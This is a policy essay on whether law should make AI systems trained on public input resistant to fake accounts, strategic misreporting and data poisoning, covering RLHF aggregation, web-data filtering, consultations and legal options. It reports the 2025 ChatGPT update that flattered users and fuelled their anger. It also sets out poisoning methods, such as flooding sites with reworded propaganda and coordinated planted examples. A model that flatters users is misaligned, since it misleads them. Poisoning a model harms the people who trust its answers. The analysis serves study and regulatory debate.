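# Should the law require AI systems trained on public input to resist manipulation?

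## How AI systems learn from the public, and what a mandate could require

Many AI systems learn partly from public input, meaning data supplied by people outside the developer. People rate a chatbot's answers, vote on posts, write web pages that companies later collect, and answer surveys about how an AI system should behave. Almost anyone can supply such data, including people who want to manipulate the system. A company might praise its own product from a thousand fake accounts, and a government might fill hundreds of websites with its version of a war. This is much like ballot stuffing, which election law tries to prevent. The question is whether the law should likewise require developers to combine public input in ways that resist manipulation, or whether weaker duties, or none, would be better.

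A system that learns from many people needs a procedure, called an aggregation rule, to turn their inputs into one result. Suppose nine people score an answer 3 out of 10, and a tenth, who wants to promote it, scores it 10. The average is 3.7 and the median (the middle score) is 3, so the tenth person raises the result only if the system uses the average. In AI training, the rule is usually much harder to see than in this example.

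### Ratings and preference votes

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers are a clear example of how an AI system can learn from the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. Staff take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from people's judgments of which answers are better, this is called preference tuning. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

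On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably contributed because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI mentioned no attack in its account. The problem was the aggregation rule, which set how much weight users' ratings had relative to the other signals.

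Developers often show people two answers and ask which is better, then use the choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score. The usual method assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u(a) and u(b) are the two scores. If the scores are equal, either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and if the gap is wide, the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to be. Training looks for the scores that best fit all the choices, implicitly treating them as though one slightly inconsistent person had made them.

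In fact, many people with different tastes make the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores then rank the answers exactly as the Borda count would. In their version of this old voting rule, an answer's count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. A developer who uses this method therefore adopts a voting rule, even without intending to.

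Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, to use made-up numbers, 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the mention is worthwhile. But counting comparisons gives 80 to 20 against the mention, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as simply a defect, since a rule that gives full weight to strong preferences can end up catering to the most extreme users. Such a rule would also reward anyone who fakes a strong preference.

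### Collected web text

When a developer trains a model on web pages, some texts have more influence than others, even though nobody votes on them. Olmo 3 is a language model with a published training recipe. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1 percent of the roughly 6 trillion tokens (word fragments) in its main training mix. A model of this kind learns by predicting the next token. Unless the developer intervenes, each copy of a text counts separately, so a text that appears a thousand times affects the model far more often than one that appears once.

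Developers alter public text before training on it. The Olmo 3 team built tools to remove duplicates across trillions of tokens, and it repeated text that it judged to be of higher quality. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on a small model for phones and similar devices, states that removing duplicates within and across sources took out 11.6 percent of the tokens in the pool. The developers did this because repeated text makes a model worse and leads it to memorise passages, but removing duplicates also affects manipulation. An article that a propagandist posts on 500 sites might count 500 times before deduplication and about once afterwards. Five hundred rewordings of the same article would probably survive, since each is a different text.

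Quality filters determine even more of what goes into the training data, and at least one relies on users' votes. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a small classifier trained to distinguish "high-quality" text from ordinary web pages. Its high-quality examples are 100,000 items from a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, plus questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each paired with its highest-voted answer. Questions were included only if they had at least three comments and their top answer had a score of at least 5. The classifier scores every web page by its resemblance to these examples, and developers keep the highest-scoring pages, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains. Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, drew its general web pages from the top 10 percent, according to *OLMo-Detect*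 (2026).

So the users of one Reddit forum helped decide which texts a language model was trained on, whatever the subject. Five votes are easy to get, though swaying a classifier with 400,000 training examples would take a great many forged answers. The filter also has effects that seem unintended. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier built the same way gave many well-formed, informative texts a 0 percent chance of being high quality. It may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a mark of poor quality. If so, a developer who uses such a filter gives news articles less weight than forum answers.

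### Organised consultations

In a consultation, somebody at least writes the rule down. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

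To choose among these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorts the participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, which produced two groups in this case. It then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72. One with 99 percent and 40 percent scores about 0.40, even if the second group is much smaller. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement scoring 0.72 would have just missed it. The researchers used that cut-off only because they wanted 95 distinct ideas, to match the number of principles on Anthropic's existing list. They then trained a model to prefer answers that fitted the public's principles.

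Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they made these choices themselves. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea many people had submitted would not count several times. They could instead have kept every statement and weighted each by its consensus score. An organised group of participants would have had more influence under some of these options than under others, and a legal rule about aggregation would have to address such differences.

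*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one clause from the experiment was used to train a deployed model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise of similar size, in which roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. After internal review, it adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

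Ovadya and colleagues place this arrangement, in which the public informs a decision that the company makes, one level above pure company control on their scale. A law that covered only the counting of votes would leave a company at that level free to ignore the count. Consultations also differ from thumbs buttons in their security. Both teams recruited their participants, so an attacker would have had to get onto the panel, not just open accounts.

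### Training and retrieval

Chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and the model draws on them for its answer. Retrieval doesn't change the trained model, so a rule about training doesn't govern what a chatbot retrieves. A model trained on balanced data could still repeat a page that a propagandist posted yesterday if its search tool ranked that page highly.

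*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes both paths for material from a Russian-linked network of websites. Developers may scrape it into training data, or a chatbot may retrieve it. Once a search engine drops a bad page, new answers no longer draw on it, but a model that learned from the page may need further training. Retrieval also has its own aggregation rule, the search engine's ranking. A statute about training would not cover that ranking, although in the EU the largest search engines already have duties under the Digital Services Act.

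### Fake accounts, misreporting and planted data

In a fake-account attack, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many people to be counted many times. The obvious defence is to count each person once, which requires a way to tell whether accounts belong to different people. The builders of Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare online videos, chose their aggregation rule with manipulation in mind. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, explain that the platform trusts accounts with e-mail addresses from certain institutions, such as the World Health Organization, but not those with Gmail addresses, because one person can easily open many. They concede that this shuts out most potential contributors and still doesn't guarantee that every account is genuine.

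Strategic misreporting occurs when real people, using their own identities, give untrue answers to move the result closer to what they want. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, is vulnerable to this. Suppose five raters rank answers A, B and C, with two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Three honestly rank B first, A second and C last, while the other two honestly rank A first, B second and C last. B wins by 8 points to 7. If A's two supporters instead rank B last, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7.

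A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two recent methods for learning from people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of the methods, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including the rater, cares about. The proof establishes that this is mathematically possible but doesn't show that raters behave this way.

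The third threat, data poisoning, means planting data to make a system trained on it behave as the attacker wants. The attacker needs neither an account with the developer nor a vote. According to Hershkovitz, the attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up, and the people it eventually misleads may never see the original material.

A defence against one of these threats may do nothing about another. An identity check stops fake accounts but not the two raters who lied about B. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to tell that lie, but it assumes that each participant is a separate person. Neither defence is easily applied to web text, where a site may represent one person or a newsroom of five hundred. Attackers can also combine methods. Coordinated inauthentic input comes from accounts or sites that work together while hiding who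 is behind them or how many people they represent. The term does not cover a trade union that openly asks its members to vote a certain way.

An early and much-cited example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay was supposed to learn more about language the more people chatted with it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within 24 hours, users had it posting offensive messages. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and said that it had taken Tay offline. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

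Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many observers believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase is a prank within one conversation, so only the learning would count as data poisoning. Hershkovitz classes Tay as data poisoning, which seems plausible, though Lee's explanation does not confirm it. Tay learned from anyone who talked to it in real time and went wrong within a day, and nothing in these sources suggests that the attackers needed fake accounts.

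### Four forms a law could take

A legislature that wanted to prevent this could regulate the developer's method, results, or procedures, or it could regulate the manipulators. Only the first two options would require a developer to combine public input in a way that resists manipulation, so they are mandates in the strict sense. The sample clauses below are invented.

A design mandate prescribes the rule or technique. It might read: "A provider that trains an AI system on ratings from the public shall count one rating per verified person for each item and shall combine those ratings by taking their median." An inspector could check compliance by reading the code. The clause suits a site with star ratings, but it does not specify how much those ratings should weigh against other reward signals, which was the issue with ChatGPT in April 2025. It also does not apply to Common Crawl, where there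 are no ratings to combine. Preliminary research found no statute that prescribes a manipulation-resistant aggregation rule for AI training, but this was well short of a systematic search of national laws, so one may exist.

A performance standard sets a measurable level of resistance and lets the developer choose how to reach it. Such a standard might read, "A provider shall ensure that no group supplying less than 1 percent of a system's public input can change more than 1 percent of its answers on a test set by the regulator." The developer could meet it with a median, deduplication, identity checks or a method not yet invented. How demanding the standard is depends on the test and the numbers. In a consultation like Anthropic's, 1 percent of the participants is ten people. In the web portion of Olmo 3's training mix, 1 percent is about 45 billion tokens. Withstanding that much hostile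 text is very different from withstanding ten hostile participants, so a single figure for all public input would make little sense.

A process duty requires a developer to look for risks and deal with them, without fixing how much resistance is enough: "A provider shall each year assess the risk that coordinated inauthentic input alters its system's behaviour, take reasonable measures to reduce that risk, and submit both to an independent audit." The Digital Services Act broadly takes this form for the largest platforms. Such a duty can cover ratings, web text and consultations, and a few more words would extend it to retrieval. Its weakness is that a company might have satisfied it and still released Tay. Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this specific one.

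The last option is a ban aimed at the manipulators: "No person shall, with intent to alter the behaviour of an AI system offered to the public, supply or publish material through accounts or websites that conceal who controls them or how many people they represent." It would place no duty on the developer. It would cover the company with a thousand fake accounts and the government with hundreds of disguised websites, if someone could identify them. It would not cover the two raters who lied about B under their own names. The word "conceal" would also need careful drafting, because the ban could otherwise cover an anonymous blogger who hopes that chatbots will pick up an argument.

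## The case for a mandate: training data works like a ballot

The most developed case for protecting public input comes from computer scientists including Lê-Nguyên Hoang, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Rachid Guerraoui, several of them at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They treat each person's data as a kind of vote that pulls a model towards what that person wants. They argue that developers do very little to protect these votes against fraud, and that good protection may be impossible for the largest models.

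### Why accuracy and security conflict

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure against planted data. The argument starts from developers' demand for text. By the paper's estimate, the world's books hold about 10 trillion words, and many of those books are unreliable. A billion people typing a page a day would produce a hundred times as much in a decade, so developers turn to what users write. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, and Wikipedia only 4 percent.

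Large models also work best when they memorise much of this text, so they can retain planted claims as well as rare facts. The people who wrote the text disagree with one another, which lets a manipulator pass for one more person with unusual views. For example, honest users asked to name the greatest tennis player of all time will choose Roger Federer, Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. If honest people all gave similar answers, a developer could spot the odd ones out. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that training can withstand manipulators in that case, provided most users are honest and each supplies enough data.

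Training is largely averaging. For each user's data, the computer works out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit that data better. It then applies the average of these adjustments to the model and repeats the process, so anyone who distorts the average also distorts the model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues then show that no rule can fully protect such an average. Suppose 999 people propose −1, one proposes +1, and the developer knows that exactly one of the thousand is a manipulator. The average of the honest proposals is −1 if the manipulator proposed +1, and about −0.998 if the manipulator proposed −1. The developer sees the same numbers in both cases, so any answer the rule gives will be wrong by at least 0.001 in one of them.

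Taken alone, the theorem guarantees a lone manipulator only about as much influence as one honest participant has. The paper's more alarming figure is for a model with a trillion parameters. If one user in a thousand is malicious, no rule can guarantee a squared error below about a million. That is a distance of 1,000, and the proposed adjustments in this example can be a million units long, so the error is about a thousandth of the maximum.

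*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a stronger reason to worry about model size. When a model has very many parameters, any two honest examples push it in almost unrelated directions, so each reveals little about how the model should change. Manipulators can make all their examples push the same way. Each planted example can then do roughly √D times as much harm as an honest one does good, where D is the number of parameters.

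Hoang proved that attackers can in effect choose the model once D ≥ 169 × (H/P)², where D is the number of model parameters, H the number of honest examples and P the number of planted ones. They can make any model they like a point where training stops if it gets there. This works even if the developer replaces the average with the geometric median, a version of the median for items that are each a long list of numbers. The threshold is about 1.7 million parameters with one planted example per hundred honest ones, and 169 million with one per thousand. Large language models have billions of parameters, which puts them above both thresholds.

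The proof covers only linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest ways to fit data. It also assumes that honest examples are spread evenly in all directions, which is unlikely to be true of web text. Hoang discusses neural networks only informally, so the result is only grounds for suspicion about language models.

Developers can also defend a model by fine-tuning it on carefully chosen examples, giving it standing instructions, and testing it before release. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare these methods to alchemy because nobody can say when they will fail. They point out that 15 percent of the searches Google receives each day are new, so testers cannot try every question in advance. In research they cite, YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, which an auditor who tried only the first phrase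 would have missed.

These examples show that the defences aren't guaranteed to work, but they may still stop most attacks. Some developers also filter web text heavily, though a filter that selects well-written, useful text might well admit well-written propaganda.

### What a protected count would look like

In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) take the comparison with voting furthest. They first argue that developers should train only on signed data, meaning data that provably comes from a known user, when a platform attracts many malicious users. This requirement would work somewhat like an electoral roll. They cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts within two years. They also suggest that groups opposed to vaccination have good reason to flood the web with claims like "vaccines kill", because models trained on that text will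 be more likely to repeat it.

Known users can lie too, so Farhadkhani and colleagues also limit how strongly each person can pull the result, a principle they call "one person, one unit-force vote". The average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's scores, so people pull harder the further their scores are from it, and exaggerating increases their influence. The median has the smallest total plain distance, so everyone pulls equally hard however extreme their score. In the earlier example, where nine people scored an answer 3 and a tenth scored it 10, the tenth person could raise the average by giving an even higher score, but not the median. Licchavi, the system Farhadkhani and colleagues designed, applies nearly the same idea to every parameter of a model, but gives less force to users who have supplied little data, because there is less evidence of what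 they want.

They are wary of the more common defence, discarding outliers. In a political dispute, the outliers may be a minority with sincere views. Discarding them also makes sense only if most people are honest, and ordinary users may learn to exaggerate if the system rewards it. Licchavi has limits too, since the team could prove it strategyproof only under extra conditions.

Requiring signed data would be drastic. It suits a site with registered accounts, but a developer cannot readily verify who wrote most of the pages in an archive like Common Crawl.

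### When society's values are the target

Designers, like outsiders, can manipulate a count. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers AI systems meant to follow society's combined values. Whoever builds such a system must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A designer could give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or favour some groups in the count, as politicians do when they gerrymander.

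Outsiders could hack the system, put pressure on its designers, or change society itself. If an AI system follows the values of everyone now alive, killing the people who disagree with you changes its values in your favour. Baum thinks a state might consider even killing them if the system were powerful enough. If AI systems were themselves given standing, somebody could mass-produce voters by copying software. This would be a fake-account attack in which every account had a genuine right to vote.

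Baum compares a rigged consultation to a sham election. Authoritarian rulers hold elections they cannot lose in order to look legitimate, and a company could use a biased consultation to claim that its AI follows the public's wishes. The researchers who ran the Anthropic consultation made many of the design choices themselves, though nothing suggests that they rigged it. A law aimed only at fake accounts would not cover those choices.

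His definition of manipulation is very broad: any action that shifts society's combined values towards what the actor prefers, including teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage. Some manipulation is therefore good, and designers need a standard for telling good from bad. They can't get that standard by asking the system what society values, because the standard helps determine the system's answer. A legislature that banned "manipulation" would have the same problem and need to say which kinds it meant.

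Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, start from a different complaint, that the public has too little influence. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and treat an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a user's question, each P is the stated preference of one affected party, and Y is the answer. In their example, a chatbot advises secondary-school students on university courses while eight institutions each want their own agenda to feature prominently.

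They would let the public help decide whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on, which values to teach it and which sources it may consult when answering. Where people must agree on a number, such as the maximum bias allowed in a recruitment tool, they suggest methods based on the median, which limit the effect of outliers and strategic votes.

Bachmann and colleagues observe that many current systems have no place for the Ps. Such a system treats everyone equally because it ignores everyone, and for the same reason it can't be manipulated through public input. Election rules require officials to count the votes and to count them honestly. A law that required only resistance to manipulation would impose the second duty without the first, and the easiest way to comply might be to stop using public input.

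### The argument as premises

Combined and put as strongly as possible, the case runs as follows:

1. Widely used AI systems affect nearly everyone, including people who never use them.
2. Public input works like votes: ratings, posts and pages move a system in the direction their authors want.
3. If nobody protects the count, influence goes to whoever fabricates the most input.
4. Providers bear only part of the resulting harm, so they will spend too little on protection.
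5. Nobody should gain extra influence over such a system by posing as many people.
6. Therefore, the state should require a minimum level of protection.

The first four premises are empirical and the fifth is moral. The conclusion also assumes that protection is achievable and that a mandate would work better than other laws.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the first premise with an estimate that recommendation algorithms generate 70 percent of YouTube views. Even if only 1 percent of those recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, that is tens of millions a day. The second premise follows from the way training averages people's data, though it fits ratings better than web text, where deduplication and filters remove many of the "votes". The third depends on how much fabricated input gets through. Facebook's 15 billion deleted accounts show that people create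 fake accounts on a huge scale, but not how many of those accounts have altered an AI system.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Microsoft and OpenAI each withdrew a misbehaving chatbot within days, so providers evidently suffer from public failures. But a slight slant in a chatbot's answers about a war would not hurt its provider until somebody noticed. The premise is therefore most plausible for hidden manipulation, which a regulator would also struggle to detect.

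Replacing the fifth premise with "one person, one vote" would claim more than the argument needs. Baum considers it defensible to give strongly held values more weight, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people whom a system affects more may deserve more say. Someone who accepts either view can still object when one person pretends to be a thousand people.

The technical work that supports a mandate also complicates the case for one. If El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right, no large model trained on unvetted public text could meet a demanding standard without losing much of its accuracy. A law that set such a standard would in effect limit the size of models or ban training them on such text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would welcome that, but a legislator who wanted chatbots to be both capable and secure would have to set a lower standard.

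### How far the analogy holds

Most contributors don't know that they are voting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that users may not know that their activity trains AI, and Bachmann and colleagues give the examples of online reviews, location data and the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Someone who reviews a restaurant is not trying to influence a chatbot, so a developer who discards the review takes no vote away. But this ignorance also helps manipulators, who know that their input affects the AI, while honest people have no reason to try to outvote them. In this respect, public input may need more protection than an election does.

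An election also puts someone in office who can tax and imprison people who voted for the loser. That is a large part of why a few hundred fake votes in a close race matter so much. A chatbot has no such power, since people can ignore its answers or switch to a competitor, and its developer can retrain it. The comparison is closest when a consultation decides something, as when a clause from the Anthropic exercise went into the training of a deployed model.

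Elections establish what people want, but people often ask chatbots what is true. If most posts about a vaccine are wrong, even an honest count of them gives the wrong answer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this, pointing out that sincere users also write hate speech and misinformation. They regard fitting a model to whatever people have written as a contestable political choice. They would prefer people to judge, through a secure process, which texts deserve repeating, and they mention Tournesol as an attempt at this. People would then vote on what AI systems should amplify, instead of having every web page counted as a vote.

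*The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, raises the further difficulty that AI systems may shape the preferences the public would use to control them. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users might teach them to reward flattery. Political parties shape voters' opinions too, but they don't count the votes in a fair election.

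### What the authors want from the law

El-Mhamdi and colleagues come closest to demanding a mandate. They ask regulators to presume that large AI models break the law, for example on data protection or discrimination, until their developers prove otherwise. Developers would need a certificate from a well-funded, independent agency before selling a model, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. This resembles a performance standard applied before release, though they don't say how much resistance to manipulation would be enough. They also call for a moratorium on deploying such models at large scale, but ask this of developers, not legislators.

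Farhadkhani and colleagues present signed data and capped influence as engineering techniques, though a legislature could turn them into a design mandate. The same is true of Hoang's suggestion that developers train models on fewer dimensions of the data to give attackers less to exploit.

Baum rejects doing nothing wherever there is significant potential for manipulation, but he does not propose a statute. He recommends a mix of ethics, to decide which manipulations are bad, and governance, to counter them. The governance could include police action against some manipulators (the fourth form of law) and precautions by designers. But he wrote in 2024 that few AI systems followed society's combined values and that most of those were for research, so he advised governments to monitor developments and act if necessary. OpenAI's use of ChatGPT users' ratings in 2025 arguably brought the need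 to act closer, although a thumbs-up reveals little about a user's values.

He also suggests building a system that mainly pursues people's wellbeing and defers to public opinion only where doing so does little harm to it. Manipulators of public opinion would then have less to gain, although they might try to corrupt the measure of wellbeing.

Bachmann and colleagues assume that some regulation of AI is necessary but propose no particular law. Their work would mainly contribute a way to measure failures. One of their tests counts how often, across many questions, a group would have received a better answer by staying silent. A regulator could set a maximum for such failures (a performance standard) or require auditors to report them (a process duty).

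In *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance argue that the law should pursue the manipulators. Their article, written with ChatGPT's help as an experiment, examines the remedies American law already offers people harmed by planted training data. A victim suing for fraud would have to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement in order to deceive, that the victim reasonably relied on it, and that harm resulted. Libel and nuisance claims raise similar problems. The hardest part is usually connecting one person's planted text to a model's output and then to somebody's loss.

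Tomlinson and colleagues propose a new legal claim called data defamation. A plaintiff would have to show that someone intentionally put false or defamatory information into a training set, that a model trained on it produced false or defamatory output, and that the output caused harm. They acknowledge that the First Amendment protects much biased, misleading and even false speech, so the claim would have to stay within exceptions such as defamation.

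The proposal would leave the problem of proof largely unsolved, since the plaintiff must still trace the output back to the planted text. It also fits ballot stuffing poorly. A company that praises its product from a thousand fake accounts may state no false fact about it, and the harm may be spread so thinly that nobody has much reason to sue. The praise is deceptive because it makes many people seem to agree, and no element of data defamation covers this.

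## The cases against: general duties, punishing manipulators, or leaving the choice to developers

Critics can accept that training data works somewhat like a ballot and still oppose a law on how to count it. Some would have the law require developers to manage the risk of manipulation, but not prescribe a method or a result. Others would punish the manipulators, and still others would let the companies that build the models decide how to weigh public input.

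### A duty to manage the risk

The European Union's lawmakers are the most prominent supporters of process duties. Their Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and their AI Act takes the same approach to the most capable general-purpose models. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, describes risk-based regulation as relying on companies' expertise and giving them work that regulators would otherwise do.

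The main argument for a general duty covering public input is that threats change faster than statutes. Suppose a legislature had responded to Tay in 2016 by requiring chatbots to filter what they learn from live conversations. That law would not have covered the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training in 2025, or the disguised websites that a chatbot may find through a search engine. A duty to assess the risk from coordinated inauthentic input would cover both fake accounts and disguised sites. Mandating a specific design can also lock in a bad technique. The geometric median was a respectable defence until Hoang showed that attackers can defeat it in simple models with enough parameters.

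Providers also know their own systems. Only OpenAI knew how much weight its other reward signals carried, so only OpenAI could have predicted what adding users' ratings would do, and it got this wrong. A legislature would have had even less chance of foreseeing the problem, and a duty to assess risks might not have prevented it either.

Critics reply that such an open-ended duty binds nobody. Palumbo points out that the DSA never defines "systemic risk". The AI Act does, but its definition includes negative effects on society as a whole, which could mean almost anything. Scholars have not agreed on a method for finding these risks either. For example, a company assessing risks to fundamental rights could look for individual users whose rights its service violates, or for damage to the conditions on which everybody's rights depend. Palumbo considers both readings plausible, and they would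 lead to different measures. If a chatbot were manipulated, one company might count the users who received a false answer, while another might examine whether a national debate had shifted.

Companies also decide which risks to reduce and how, under the European Commission's supervision. They have an obvious interest in choosing what suits them commercially. Palumbo calls their powers "quasi-regulatory" because they must balance free expression against contested values such as "civic discourse", which legislatures and governments normally do.

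The opposite worry is that officials will informally fill the gaps in a vague duty. Enarsson notes in *Countering 'Lawful but Awful' Disinformation Online* that the DSA was criticized for lacking clear demands on disinformation even before it took full effect. The Commission has since steered platforms through codes and guidance that are not formally binding. One such code, on disinformation, became an official code of conduct in July 2025, and the Commission treats it as a compliance benchmark for the companies that sign it. Palumbo warns that it may become hard to tell a company's decisions from the Commission's. A vague duty can therefore demand too little of companies or let officials demand more than any parliament voted for.

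Much of this vagueness comes from how much the DSA covers, and a duty confined to manipulated input would be easier to define. A provider could submit ratings from fake accounts it created and measure how much its model changed. The hard part would be deciding how much protection is enough. Suppose a provider finds that 200 disguised websites can raise the share of answers repeating a false claim from 2 percent to 10 percent, and it then brings the 10 percent down to 6 percent. Someone still has to decide whether that counts as "reasonable measures." A legislature can leave the decision to a regulator or write a number into the law, but writing in a number would turn the process duty into a performance standard.

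### Punishing the manipulators

Tomlinson and colleagues would use the law against people who plant false or defamatory training data. The case for this is partly moral. A company that submits a thousand fake ratings deceives both the provider and its users, so fining the provider punishes a victim of the fraud and leaves the company free to manipulate another chatbot.

Punishment can also be more selective than a technical defence. Limits on outliers affect sincere minorities, whereas a ban on disguised input leaves a trade union or a church free to organise openly. Nor would lawmakers have to tell developers how to build a model. A ban would probably work best against businesses, since a hotel chain that buys fake praise can be found and fined, and has a reputation to lose. It would still need careful drafting, because a broad ban could cover artists who poison their own images to protest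 against AI training.

The obvious weakness of punishing manipulators is that many are abroad or anonymous. An American or Israeli court can do little, for example, to the people behind the Russian-linked network of websites that Hershkovitz describes if they stay in Russia. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in a 2024 opinion that foreign people and companies abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the US. Congress could therefore probably restrict their disguised input more easily than that of Americans, but the police often cannot reach them.

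Anonymity also makes domestic manipulators hard to punish. Investigators would usually need the provider's account records and logs to discover who was behind a thousand accounts, and they would have nothing to work from if the provider kept none. Punishment may therefore depend on at least a modest duty on providers to keep records.

The argument that the provider is a victim is also incomplete, because it leaves out the users. If a thief takes customers' card numbers from a shop's unlocked drawer, the shop and its customers are both victims, but only the shop could have locked the drawer. A legislature can both punish thieves and require locks. Punishing manipulators could replace a mandate only if it deterred enough of them by itself, which seems unlikely when the manipulators are governments and more plausible when they are hotels.

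### Leaving the choice to developers

Anyone who trains a chatbot must decide whether forum votes should count for more than newspaper articles, or a doctor's judgment for more than a thousand users' ratings, and no answer is neutral. People who would leave these decisions to developers regard them as editorial, like a newspaper's choice of letters to print.

Decisions about training data are also commercial. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is suing California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026), the company argues that developers curate datasets to gain an advantage over rivals, and that the datasets are valuable because they are secret. Developers also have their own reasons to protect data quality. For example, they removed duplicates from web text without any law requiring it.

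The last argument in this case is that an official with the power to decide which input is "inauthentic" could apply the word to a protest movement that the government dislikes. In its lawsuit, xAI made the related complaint that California was trying to influence the views its models express by targeting their training data. Others defend the same freedom for social media, though they were not writing about AI training. Chamber of Progress' *SCOTUS says content moderation protected by First Amendment* (2024) welcomed the Supreme Court's recognition that curation by algorithm is protected speech, and Kosseff read the same decision as reaffirming the Court's hands-off approach to online speech.

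The argument from commercial incentives is the weakest part of this position. Customers punish faults that they notice and dislike, but they may enjoy being flattered, so a company that follows their ratings could make its chatbot worse while pleasing them. Developers can also rig the count themselves, as Baum points out. Developers may therefore choose badly, but in the United States the Constitution may still protect their choice.

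### What the Supreme Court decided in Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Texas law forbade platforms to do any of these things because of a post's viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued to block both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages. But it also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

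Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that selecting and arranging other people's speech is also a form of expression. She relied on earlier rulings that a newspaper need not print a politician's reply to its criticism, and that the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade need not admit a group whose message they didn't want. Facebook and YouTube make similar choices when they use their written standards to decide which posts to show. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but the Court held that a state may not override a private speaker's choices to achieve a better balance of views.

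In the 1974 newspaper case, supporters of the right of reply argued that modern media empires could manipulate public opinion. The Court had some sympathy with that concern but rejected the right of reply because it replaced editors' judgment with government regulation. Evidence that somebody is manipulating the public is therefore not enough to justify state control over editing.

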